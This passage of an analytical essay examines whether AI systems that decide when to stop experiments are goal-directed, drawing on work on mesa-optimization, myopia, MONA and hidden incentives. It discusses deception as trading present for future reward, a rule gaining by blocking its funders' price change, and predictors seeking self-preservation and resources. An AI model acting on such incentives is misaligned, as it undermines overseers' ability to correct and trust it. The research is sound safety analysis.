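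One weakness of Kenton and colleagues' procedure is that its result depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the investigator leaves out a system's ultimate goal, the procedure labels the direct causes of that goal as the goal instead. The laboratory presumably wants to know the melting point so that it can make a better alloy, so if the model omitted the alloy, the procedure would wrongly label information as the laboratory's final goal. That label would be correct for the one-step rule, which would go on measuring even if nobody was ever going to use the result.

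### The predictive test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. One reason they wanted a new measure is that the same system can be drawn with or without the separate mechanisms that Kenton and colleagues' causal test needs, and the test finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. They also wanted to measure the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes or no.

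The measure starts from a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value. It then describes how a system pursuing U would behave at every level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. For a single decision, this means choosing option d in situation s with a probability proportional to

exp( β · E[ U | d, s ] ),

where β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score is the accuracy of the best such prediction minus the accuracy of a random guess:

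score = max over β of E[ ln π_β(d | s) ] − ln(1/k),

where π_β is the predicted probability of the option actually taken, E is the average over the system's behaviour and k is the number of options. The score for one decision lies between 0 and ln k. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative and the measure only records how well the utility function predicts the behaviour.

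Now apply this to a stopping decision. Before each decision, a system sees whether the next experiment is cheap or dear, and the two are equally likely. The utility is 1 for continuing when the experiment is cheap or stopping when it is dear, and 0 otherwise. A system pursuing this utility would make the right choice with probability

q = exp(β) / (1 + exp(β))

in either situation.

An adaptive rule that continues when the experiment takes few resources and stops when it takes many always makes the right choice. The prediction improves as q approaches 1, where its average log probability is 0. The rule's score is therefore 0 − ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

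A rule that always stops is right half the time. The average log probability of its behaviour is ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = ½, where it equals −ln 2. The score is therefore −ln 2 + ln 2 = 0, which means the supposed goal predicts the rule's behaviour no better than a coin toss.

The score of zero depends on cheap and expensive experiments being equally common. If 90 percent of them were expensive, the best prediction would be q = 0.9 and "always stop" would score 0.368. It would look partly goal-directed only because stopping usually happened to be right.

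The choice of utility function matters even more. Suppose the utility is 1 for stopping and 0 for continuing, whatever the price. With a very large β, this utility correctly predicts that the system always stops, so "always stop" now scores ln 2 as well. If any utility function is allowed, every deterministic rule gets the maximum score, because one can assign 1 to whatever the rule does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

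MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid this trivial result, so they base the utility on chosen target variables that exclude the system's own actions. If the only target is whether the laboratory made the worthwhile choice, "always stop" scores 0 under every utility function. But if the target is the money spent, it scores ln 2 again, because stopping always saves money. That score might even be right, since a laboratory that never runs another experiment would behave the same way whether its director wanted to save money or a fault made it stop every time.

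The same calculation distinguishes the four stopping rules in the alloy example. Suppose six measurements are complete, and the laboratory is equally likely to have the original instrument or the noisy one. A seventh measurement would yield 0.067 nats of information with the original instrument and 0.048 with the noisy one. If a measurement must yield more than 0.05 nats to be worthwhile, the seventh is worthwhile only with the original. The fixed budget and the threshold rule continue with either instrument, so they score 0. The one-step and full-horizon rules continue only with the original, so they score ln 2.

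If the laboratory only ever uses the original instrument, however, all four rules measure nine times and then stop, which is the single best plan. Each makes the same ten decisions and gets the maximum score of 10 ln 2, or 6.93, so a budget of nine appears exactly as goal-directed as a system that plans the whole campaign. MacDermott and colleagues are aware that their measure covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system. They suggest that deliberately changing those situations, as in the causal test, might distinguish real goals from apparent ones.

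They interpret the score as evidence that a system is pursuing a goal and not acting at random. Ten decisions can therefore produce a score ten times as high as one, and a goal that is easy to achieve produces a lower score. In a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a target beside a cliff, widening the target from one square to three lowered the best policy's score on the true goal from 37.8 to 16.8. The alloy campaign has a similar problem, because its payoff is so flat near the peak that a good result is weak evidence that the rule was aiming for it.

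A rival measure depends more on how far ahead a system looks. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, generate policies by two methods, for example by drawing them at random and by finding near-optimal policies for problems with rewards in only a few places. A policy's score is how many times more likely it is under the second method:

G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) / P(π | random choice).

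Policies that succeed when rewards are rare tend to look far ahead. So in the drug trial with the sealed record, this measure should favour the full-horizon rule over the one-step rule, which stops before the first test.

It might also be biased against stopping. In Xu and Rivera's small test problems, the policies that scored as more goal-directed spent less time in states that lead straight back to themselves. A finished campaign is such a state, so a rule might score lower for stopping early even when stopping early was right.

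### The mechanism test

The predictive test uses only behavioural evidence. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) instead looks at the algorithm that produces the behaviour. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search itself and is only the product of its designer's search.

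The fixed budget contains only a number and a counter, so it is not an optimizer. The threshold rule isn't one either, because it has a target level of uncertainty but never scores options against it. The one-step rule scores its two options and picks the better one, which meets the definition with the smallest search possible. The full-horizon rule searches through entire plans and clearly qualifies.

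The same behaviour can come from a system with no search. A programmer could work out the best number of measurements for each of the three instruments in the alloy example and store the answers in a table. A program that looked up these numbers would match the one-step rule in all three cases and earn the same predictive score. Hubinger and colleagues state that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, can never be an optimizer of the kind that concerns them. Similarly, in the proofreading example, it takes a search to find that four readings are best, but a program that counts to four doesn't repeat that search.

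In contrast, the network with learned continuation values would barely pass the mechanism test, because it still compares two options even when its estimates are out of date.

With a stopping rule that people have written, anyone can check for a search by reading the code. A trained system is more difficult, because a search might develop inside the network without anyone having designed it. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when this would be useful. Let P be the total optimisation that training can provide, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Training must spend f(x) bits to produce a system that can do x bits of search whenever it runs. It spreads the remainder over N situations that each need a different response. The optimisation available in each situation is then

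( P − f(x) ) / N + x.

Another bit of internal search is worthwhile as long as it takes the training process less than N bits to add. If a network only has to end one type of campaign, N is small, and training might as well fix the right number of experiments directly. If it has to end campaigns in thousands of different fields, N is large, and an internal search becomes much more useful. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it gives some reason to think a general-purpose stopping system is more likely to contain a search than a specialised one.

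They also admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing a goal coherently. The one-step rule compares two numbers and takes the larger. If that counts as a search, a great many ordinary programs are optimizers.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test to the stopping rule alone, without the people or the training process that produced it. The predictive scores are for the decision after six measurements, with the original and noisy instruments equally likely.

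| Rule | Preference test | Causal test | Predictive test | Mechanism test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | No preference | Fails | 0 | No search |
| Threshold rule | Doubtful: tends towards low uncertainty but ranks no outcomes | Fails | 0 | No search |
| One-step rule | Prefers information at a set price | Passes | ln 2 | Minimal search over two options |
| Full-horizon rule | Prefers information at a set price | Passes if recalculated, fails if learned and frozen | ln 2 | Search over whole plans, or over two options if learned |

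The tests mostly agree about the extremes. A fixed budget counts as goal-directed only under the predictive test, and only when nobody has observed it in varied conditions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes the underlying problem as circular, because if outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, it also becomes the definition, however different the processes behind it.

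The tests disagree about the threshold rule for another reason. One might reasonably say that the rule prefers low uncertainty, in a loose sense, because its campaigns continue until uncertainty is low. But that description wrongly predicts what the rule does with the faulty instrument, where it keeps measuring with no prospect of success. The causal test shows this, so it deserves more weight here than the loose preference.

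The full-horizon rule produces a sharper conflict between tests. A network with frozen continuation values passes the mechanism test because it compares options, but fails the causal test because it doesn't adapt when the instrument changes. A lookup table with an entry for every instrument passes the causal test, since its choices change with the instrument just as the one-step rule's do, but it fails the mechanism test because it contains no search. The table would fail the causal test only if someone introduced an instrument it had no entry for.

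*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that behavioural and mechanistic accounts both struggle to say where goal-directedness begins, and concludes that nobody can measure it objectively. The stopping rules support part of this. The results depend on which outcomes the observer compares, which target variables the observer chooses and whether the system includes its makers. But the observer can state these choices, and once they are fixed, the results are no longer a matter of opinion. For example, anyone who looks at the one-step rule alone and gives it a noisier instrument will find that it stops at a higher level of uncertainty.

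The causal and mechanism tests are the most informative about whether a system chooses its outputs because of their expected outcomes, since the predictive test can't distinguish a reason from a coincidence unless conditions are varied. Both are easy to apply when the stopping rule is a few lines of code, but harder with a trained system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goals may behave well when doing so is useful to it. A trained system that ended every trial campaign at the right point might have learned to value information, or to end campaigns where its evaluators would approve. To find out which, researchers would have to set up campaigns in which these would lead to different stopping points,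 or examine the network itself.

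## The argument that choosing when to stop introduces a goal

By the preference and causal tests, a rule that weighs another experiment against its cost has a mild goal. A more ambitious argument holds that any system able to stop a campaign well must have a goal, however its developers built it. If that is right, a predictor can't take over the stopping decision and remain free of goals. The argument runs as follows:

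1. To stop a campaign well, a system has to compare the futures that would follow from stopping and from continuing.
2. To compare those futures, it has to place a value on each.
3. A system that chooses an output for the value of its expected results is goal-directed.
4. Therefore, a system that stops campaigns well is goal-directed.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims from authors with different aims. Cheng and Huan support the claim about comparing futures, since they prove that the best policy weighs the reward for stopping against the expected value of continuing. They want more efficient experiments and make no claim about agency. The claim about values comes from classical decision theory, which Bengio and colleagues summarise in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI. On this account, a rational agent acts as though it had beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and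 preferences, in the form of utilities, and it maximises expected utility. The link to goal-directedness is close to their own view. In their 2026 paper, they contrast a system that honestly predicts the consequences of actions with one that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes, and they call only the latter an agent.

The published work most similar to the whole argument is the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It predicts that tool AIs, which only compute and inform, will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents, which act on their own, "because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems." That prediction is about performance. The argument above goes further by implying that a tool that matched an agent at deciding when to end a campaign would already be an agent of sorts.

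Bengio and colleagues consider a similar objection in their 2026 paper, that competitive AI systems would have to run experiments and adapt to what they find, which "might seem inherently agentic". They reply that people or a scaffold can do the acting while the predictor stays unchanged. In replying this way, they accept that part of the arrangement may be agentic, and they do not test the premises.

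### Stopping well without a comparison

Neither a fixed budget nor a threshold rule involves comparing possible futures, but both stopped the alloy campaign at the best point. The claim that stopping well requires a comparison is therefore false if taken literally.

A defender could answer that somebody made the comparison earlier. Cheng and Huan describe a medical example, a rule that Berry and colleagues designed for dose-finding drug trials. The rule determined whether to abandon the drug, continue the search or move on to a confirmatory trial. Its designers worked out the decisions beforehand, by backward calculation and simulation, and put them in a table indexed by a few summaries of how much the treatment helps. During the trial, anyone could look up the next step without comparing the options.

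Cheng and Huan's theorem allows for this, because it states which decisions the best policy makes without specifying the process that produces them.

However, a table is only useful for the campaigns its author had in mind. In the alloy laboratory, the threshold that suited the original instrument led to 36 measurements with the noisy one, at a net loss. A general predictor that advised on alloys, drugs and seedlings would constantly encounter instruments and costs that nobody had listed. To stop well reliably in those cases, it would have to compare futures itself. The premise therefore holds for a general-purpose system, but not for a specialised one.

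### Forecasting a value and holding one

Suppose the first stain on the dead seedlings has turned blue, so the probability of a fungus is 0.8. A predictor might forecast that a second staining test would provide 0.126 nats of information on average, use two millilitres of stain and take an hour. These forecasts don't determine whether to run the test, because that also depends on how much stain the information is worth, which can't be learned from the data. Two laboratories with the same forecasts could decide differently because one was short of stain.

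Sometimes the rate doesn't matter. If the predictor forecasts that the test will provide no information, any laboratory that wants to save stain should stop. But this conclusion still depends on wanting to save stain, so a comparison always needs at least a ranking of the outcomes.

The ranking can belong to someone other than the predictor. A scaffold could query the predictor for the probability that the laboratory's director, shown these results, would end the campaign. The predictor would then be forecasting the director's judgement about information and stain, as a pollster forecasts an election without favouring a candidate. Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction when they argue that a predictor can model agents, and even forecast the effects of its own answers, while still giving its honest estimate. So the premise shows that ending the campaign depends on someone's values,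 but these could be the director's rather than the predictor's.

It also matters what the value covers. The stopping rules described so far value information, but a grower presumably cares more about the seedlings. Suppose the grower can treat the next tray with fungicide or with minerals, and only the right treatment will save it. After one blue stain, fungicide has an 80 percent chance of success. A second blue stain would strengthen the case for fungicide, while a colourless one would return the two theories to even odds. Neither result gives the grower a reason to switch to minerals, so the average chance of saving the tray stays where it was:

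0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80.

A one-step rule would run the second stain if it values information at 0.05 nats per test, but would stop if it values saved trays instead.

Looking further ahead changes the grower's answer. There is a 32 percent chance that the second stain stays colourless, and a third stain would then raise the chance of choosing the right treatment from 50 to 80 percent. The plan to use a third stain only if the second stays colourless is therefore worth 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096 of a tray. It needs 1.32 stains on average, so if each stain costs as much as 5 percent of a tray, the plan costs 0.066 of a tray and continuing is worthwhile. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) explains in similar terms that looking only one step ahead tends to end a search too early, because it often takes more than one result to change a decision.

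The rule that values saved trays has a goal in the greenhouse, and with more options, the same goal could favour treating, moving or replacing the seedlings. The rule that values information gives no weight to whether seedlings live. It ranks a tray that died for a known reason above one that recovered for an unknown reason.

The claim that the stopping decision *introduces* the goal is also debatable. Cheng and Huan point out that adding a stopping decision doesn't require a new objective, because it only makes the number of experiments another variable to optimise. If a generator already selects experiments for how informative they are, a stopping rule based on the value of information applies the same criterion to another choice. The rule does add a way to weigh information against the resources an experiment uses, which a generator doesn't need when it ranks experiments that use equal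 resources.

### When the goal is knowledge

A system that stops or continues because of the information it expects to gain is goal-directed in the sense used here. But this kind of goal may not lead to the dangers that make people wary of agents, such as resisting shutdown or accumulating power.

The concern has some basis. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI system which maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might make the world more predictable to improve that accuracy. In the alloy laboratory, a system that sought low uncertainty about whatever was in the crucible could replace the alloy with pure lead, whose melting point is in reference books. Their 2026 paper also discusses the worry that a capable system with any persistent goal, including accurate prediction, tends to develop subgoals such as preserving itself and acquiring resources.

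A stopping rule can't swap the metal, because its only outputs are "stop" and "continue". It could still waste resources by continuing for too long, but a penalty for each experiment limits this. At the start of the seedling campaign, the uncertainty about the cause is 0.693 nats, so no series of tests can provide more information than that about the cause on average. With a penalty of 0.05 nats per test, a plan that averaged 14 tests or more would lose more in penalties than it could gain in information, and running no tests would be better. Hay and colleagues prove a similar limit for programs that gather evidence before a decision. On average, the best policy collects no more pieces of evidence than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each piece, though a single run can exceed this limit.

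These limits apply only if the question stays fixed. A system that valued knowledge in general and could keep finding new questions would always have more to learn.

*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) offers some evidence on when a system acquires new capabilities. In its simulated problems, a program investigates a hidden circuit and can either run a weak test immediately or first build a new capability. Building reveals nothing about the circuit, so methods that scored actions by their information gain chose the weak test. The paper's own planner estimates the total resources needed to reach a goal and is designed to build first when that route appears to need fewer.

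People fear that AI agents will acquire means for later use, but a preference for immediate information didn't produce that behaviour here. The test's design largely guarantees this result, since building yields no information and the tie-breaking rule never favours it. Valuing knowledge doesn't rule out the behaviour over a longer horizon. In the drug trial with the sealed record, the full-horizon rule chose a test that was useless by itself, because it made the next one informative. The same reasoning could favour building an instrument or obtaining a larger budget if the system had those options.

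The premise about goal-directedness therefore still holds, but it doesn't imply the usual dangers, which also require a long horizon and a wider choice of actions than a stopping rule has.

### Programs that decide when to stop thinking

One objection is that the argument also applies to ordinary programs that decide when to stop, and hardly anyone would call those programs agents. For example, a program can find the square root of 2 by Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess. Starting from 1, it produces 1.5, 1.41667, 1.414216 and 1.41421356, then stops because the last change was smaller than a tolerance of 0.0001.

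The example is weaker than it looks because the argument doesn't apply to a program with a threshold rule. It doesn't apply to a thermostat for the same reason, and *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* observes that most people would not regard a thermostat as a true agent.

Rational metareasoning, the theory of how a program should choose its own computations, provides better examples. A game-playing program has to decide which moves to examine, when to stop examining them, and which move to make. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the aim as maximising the rewards of the resulting decisions minus a penalty for the computations, and includes a special action that ends deliberation. According to Hay and colleagues, Matheson drew on work on the value of information to show in 1968 that decision theory could handle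 the choice of computations, and I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. Russell and Wefald later added an explicit model of what each computation might reveal, and applied it to Othello.

In Hay and colleagues' version, the value of a policy is

V = E[ max μ(i) − cN ],

where N is the number of computations before the program stops, c is the cost of each, and μ(i) is the expected value of action i in the light of the results. For example, suppose a familiar move wins half the time, while an unfamiliar move has an unknown chance of winning, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The program can simulate games that begin with the unfamiliar move. A win in the first simulation would raise that move's estimated chance to 2/3, and a loss would lower it to 1/3. The expected value of the better move would therefore rise from 1/2 to

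½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ = 7/12,

a gain of 0.083. Later simulations bring less. If each costs as much as 0.001 of a win, Hay and colleagues' bound implies that the best policy runs at most 0.25 / 0.001 − 3 = 247 of them.

A program that follows this policy satisfies all the premises. It compares stopping with continuing, weighing wins against computation used, and picks the better one. The theory applies equally to simulated and physical evidence. Hay and colleagues note that in the classical form of the problem, the evidence might be physical samples from a batch of products. A factory might have one supplier whose parts pass inspection half the time and another it knows nothing about. It could use the same calculation to decide how many parts to test. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* likewise treats deliberating and gathering information as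 one problem of choosing how to use limited resources.

The objection also applies to Scientist AI itself. Bengio and colleagues suggest that its inference machine could spend a variable amount of time generating explanations, arguments and proofs before it answers. They would train it to do this with an objective that favours explanations that are short and reduce uncertainty in the answer. The objective therefore weighs information against a penalty for longer explanations, much as the one-step rule weighs information against a penalty for measuring. If preferring information subject to such a penalty is enough to make a system goal-directed, the design would have a goal before anyone ran an experiment.

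Someone who finds this absurd could deny that choosing an output for its expected results makes a system goal-directed, but would then find it hard to explain why a chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed. It is more consistent to accept that the game-playing program has a small goal in its deliberation, and that a variable-time predictor may have one too. Goals would then be common in computing, and knowing that a system is goal-directed would tell us little about how dangerous it is.

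### What experiments change

Defenders of the argument can reply that experiments differ from computations. The computations in *Learning to select computations* "have no external effects" and only incur a penalty, whereas experiments can use up rare materials, occupy instruments that other people need, and harm patients.

Hay and colleagues distinguish metareasoning from what statisticians call bandit problems, in which every trial is a real action with real consequences. For example, the familiar move could be a treatment that cures half of its patients, and the unfamiliar move an untested drug. A simulation usually takes the same computing time however good the simulated action is, but a failure in a real trial leaves a patient ill.

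A constant penalty per experiment would therefore not be enough for the drug trial, because the right time to stop also depends on what happens to the patients, during the trial and afterwards. A rule that took this into account would have a goal about the outside world as well as about what the laboratory knows, and people have more reason to worry about goals of that kind.

Thinking and experimenting also reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues distinguish computational uncertainty, which more computing can reduce, from uncertainty due to a lack of data. With the data fixed, a predictor that thinks for longer gets closer to the correct probability, so the decision to stop thinking affects only how accurately it reports what the evidence supports. An experiment adds to the data and so changes the correct probability, which means that the decision to stop experimenting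 affects the evidence itself.

The line between computations and external actions is not always sharp. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, points out that both may draw on the same resources, such as time and energy. A long computation on thousands of processors can use far more time and energy than a stain test. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) notes that a program operating a graphical interface may have to act on its environment to obtain an observation, and that a single tool may both return information and carry out actions.

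More importantly, the reply addresses the effects of a decision, when the argument is about the reasons for it. If the factory's system and the game-playing program use the same calculation, they are equally goal-directed. The factory's system is still more agentic, because it uses up real parts and so has greater affordances.

### The version that survives

With these corrections, the argument becomes narrower:

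1. To stop well in campaigns that nobody has worked out beforehand, a system has to compare what it expects from stopping with what it expects from continuing.
2. The comparison requires a ranking of outcomes, which the forecasts alone do not provide.
3. A system that stops or continues because of such a ranking is goal-directed towards whatever the ranking covers.
4. Therefore, a system that stops well in such campaigns has a goal, when taken as a whole.

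The conclusion applies to the predictor together with whatever turns its forecasts into decisions, so the predictor itself may still have no goal. The conclusion also doesn't settle how broad the goal is. In the alloy laboratory, the goal is information about one melting point at a set price, and the system can only take another measurement or stop. This goal is about as modest as that of a game-playing program that decides how many moves to examine. If the laboratory also let the system weigh the profits from a successful alloy, the goal would be broader.

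## The counter-argument that a fixed, short-sighted rule is only a procedure

A goal as modest as the alloy laboratory's might not be the system's own goal at all. One could argue that when people write a simple stopping rule and a program applies it, the program is only doing arithmetic:

1. People wrote the rule before the campaign began, and nothing in the campaign changes it.
2. The rule looks at most one experiment ahead.
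3. The rule carries no aim from one decision to the next, only the recorded data.
4. Applying such a rule is therefore calculation, and any goal behind it belongs to its authors.

The counter-argument is mostly right about fixed budgets and threshold rules, since both failed the causal and mechanism tests. The one-step rule passed both tests, so the counter-argument can't show that it has no preference. At most, it can show that the preference comes from the people who designed the rule and extends only to the next experiment.

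The premise about memory supports the counter-argument less than it seems to. Suppose a power cut wipes the alloy laboratory's program after five measurements, and a technician starts a fresh copy with the same rule and the same notebook. A one-step rule would still stop after nine, but so would a full-horizon rule, which recalculates its plan from the data each time. The rules differ in whether one decision depends on later ones. A one-step rule never runs an experiment for the sake of a later one, whereas the full-horizon rule in the drug trial opens the sealed record only because it predicts that it will compare the groups afterwards.

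AI alignment researchers call this kind of short-sightedness myopia, and some of them hope it could make AI systems safer. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Hubinger and Xu explain that deception can be seen as giving up reward now for reward later, which a short-sighted system should have no reason to do. They add that there are several ways such a system could still be deceptive.

### When a short-sighted rule matches a planner

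In monotone problems such as the alloy campaign, a one-step rule makes the same decisions as full planning, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. If the planner has a goal, it seems arbitrary to call the planner an agent and the one-step rule a procedure.

The overlap extends beyond monotone problems. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to train AI agents called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to maximise its total reward over a whole task. MONA teaches it to maximise only the score for the present step, but that score includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

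score = immediate reward + estimated future usefulness.

If the estimate equals the value of the best continuation, the agent's choices are provably optimal for the whole task. In the drug trial, including that estimate raises the score for opening the record from −0.2 to 0.6 bits, so a rule that scores only the next step opens the record and then compares the groups. The rule chooses as a planner would because someone else did the planning and put the result into the score.

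Redefining what counts as one step has a similar effect. If the clinic treats opening the record and comparing the groups as a single experiment with a penalty of 0.4 bits, an ordinary one-step rule selects it, because the full bit it yields exceeds the penalty. If one experiment is a two-year trial, looking one experiment ahead means looking two years ahead. The premise about short-sightedness therefore has to cover both how people score an experiment and what they count as a single experiment.

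Defenders can reply that the two kinds of rule still behave differently, as they did in the original drug trial, when neither the score nor the step contains hidden planning. An investigator who isn't sure what a system is doing can set up a similar campaign and watch how the system behaves. If the rule is written down, reading the code is enough.

Watching a trained system's behavior is less conclusive. Hubinger and Xu distinguish myopic training, which rewards only the present step, from myopic cognition, in which the system itself considers only the present step. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and they admit that it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. Abram Demski similarly notes in *Partial Agency* (2019) that a system that searches internally could give short-sighted answers throughout training while holding longer-term values.

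### Whose preference is the price?

A threshold or a price per experiment already seems to express a preference, and under the counter-argument that preference belongs to the funders. They chose the price, but as with the chess program, that doesn't settle the matter. A more revealing question is what happens when the funders change their minds.

Suppose the alloy laboratory has taken five measurements, and the funders announce that the price will rise from 0.05 to 0.1 nats from the seventh measurement onwards. Under the old price, a full-horizon rule would have taken four more measurements, for a net gain of 0.055 nats. Under the new price, it will take only the sixth, for a net gain of 0.027 nats. The change therefore reduces the rule's calculated net gain by 0.028 nats, and blocking it for less than that would leave the rule better off by its own calculation.

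Under the one-step rule, the sixth measurement is worth 0.027 nats both before and after the announcement. The calculation doesn't include later prices, so the rule gains nothing by protecting the present price. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general result of this kind using control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could help the agent do better. They show that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has these incentives over every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has them only over the present step.

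The one-step rule would still favour a lower price for the next measurement if it could bring that about. Both rules can only stop or continue, so the difference between them would matter in practice only in a system with more options. But the difference is a reason to call the one-step rule's price the funders' preference, because they chose it and can change it at any time, and the rule gives no weight to keeping it. The rule still acts on the current price, so the conclusion that the system as a whole has a goal still holds.

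### Many small steps

A series of short-sighted decisions can have a large combined result. If the funders required each alloy measurement to have an expected information gain of at least 0.001 nats, the one-step rule would lead to 499 measurements, although it evaluates only one at a time. If each measurement used up a gram of a rare metal that another laboratory needed, the campaign would use almost half a kilogram, and the rule would not account for the shortage. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) yet produce coherent paragraphs.

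However, a system can have a large effect without aiming for it. The one-step rule would still take 499 measurements if the other laboratory closed or if the shortage became twice as harmful. The shortage plays no part in the rule's decisions, so it is a side effect rather than a goal, though it still harms the laboratory that needed the metal.

A short-sighted system can also, by luck, produce a result that looks planned. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that considers only one step earns 91, the highest possible total, while an agent that considers two steps earns −91. The choice with the best immediate result also happens to be the best in the long run. They can't prove that short-sighted training prevents every multi-step scheme, because each step might happen to be rewarded immediately. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate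 search for schemes.

This seems right, because a long scheme usually needs many decisions to fit together. Suppose the predictor in the alloy laboratory doubles its forecast of the information from the tenth measurement, and its other forecasts are correct. Under the one-step rule, the laboratory takes one measurement too many and then stops. To extend the campaign from nine measurements to 19, the predictor would have to double every forecast. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that such patterns are rare unless something in training favours them.

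Short-sightedness doesn't limit the harm a single step can do. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, told AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, that the method doesn't prevent all bad behaviour, because an agent can still seek approval in undesirable ways within one step. Similarly, a one-step stopping rule doesn't make the next experiment safe.

### Selecting rules by how campaigns end

The remaining objection is the most serious, because it doesn't depend on anything inside an individual decision. Suppose a clinic runs many trials with sealed records and tries several one-step rules, which differ only in whether they give 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 bits of credit for opening a record. The penalty for each test is 0.2 bits, so only the rule that gives 0.3 opens the record. It then compares the groups and earns 0.6 bits per campaign, while the other rules stop immediately and earn nothing. If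 the clinic keeps the rule whose campaigns earned the most, it will keep the one that opens sealed records.

The surviving rule still looks only one experiment ahead. But it gives credit for opening records because of what happened one step later in earlier campaigns, so selection has restored the foresight that the rule's designers left out. If the clinic lost the patients' results, making the comparison impossible, the rule would keep opening records until the clinic selected a new rule. The rule on its own therefore fails the causal test for this longer-term aim, but the rule and the selection process together pass it.

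Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, produced this effect in small learning systems. They studied systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they later receive, such as a news service that drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and revealed if the learner would act on it with enough training.

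They built two tests in which a short-sighted learner and a far-sighted one should behave differently. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, and the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

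The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The training counts only the present round's reward, so the learner should defect.

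With ordinary training, learners almost always behaved short-sightedly in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the measure of error stayed the same, but large populations now often failed the tests, making worse predictions or cooperating for the sake of later rounds. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection.

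Some populations failed even when selection took place after every round and used only that round's reward. A likely reason is that a learner that always cooperates earns 0 in a typical round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so selection copies the cooperators. Each cooperator would have earned more in that round by defecting, but it still outscores the defectors because of its own earlier moves.

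Two further experiments separated the possible causes. In the first, the outer process instead adjusted learners to increase their total reward over an interval, and cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. The second used no outer process and trained learners with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time although its training ignored future rewards. Its present move usually matched its previous one, so cooperation coincided with good rewards and the estimated value of cooperating was too high. Removing selection is therefore not always enough to make a trained system short-sighted.

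Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each inherits the results of another's choices. In the two tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly its original level in most cases, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had improved prediction accuracy but also made readers' interests drift faster and further.

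These learners were tiny (the prisoner's dilemma policy had a single adjustable number), so the results demonstrate a mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in large systems. Demski's essay gives a reason to think the mechanism isn't inevitable. Suppose a neural network could make a later question easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. If training scores each answer separately, it penalises the worse answer. The later improvement reinforces the parts of the network that took advantage of the easier question, not specifically the parts that made it easier. Demski tentatively concludes that learning processes tend to produce partial agency by default, meaning that a system pursues its goal through only some of the means available to it.

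The two accounts are compatible because the behaviour that selection favours depends on what is scored. Scoring each decision separately, in situations the system didn't create, favours short-sighted decisions, while scoring whole campaigns favours whatever makes campaigns end well. To tune a one-step rule without reintroducing long-run aims, a laboratory could borrow the idea behind context swapping and score each version's next decision in situations taken from campaigns that other versions had run.

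### Later experiments with language models and approval

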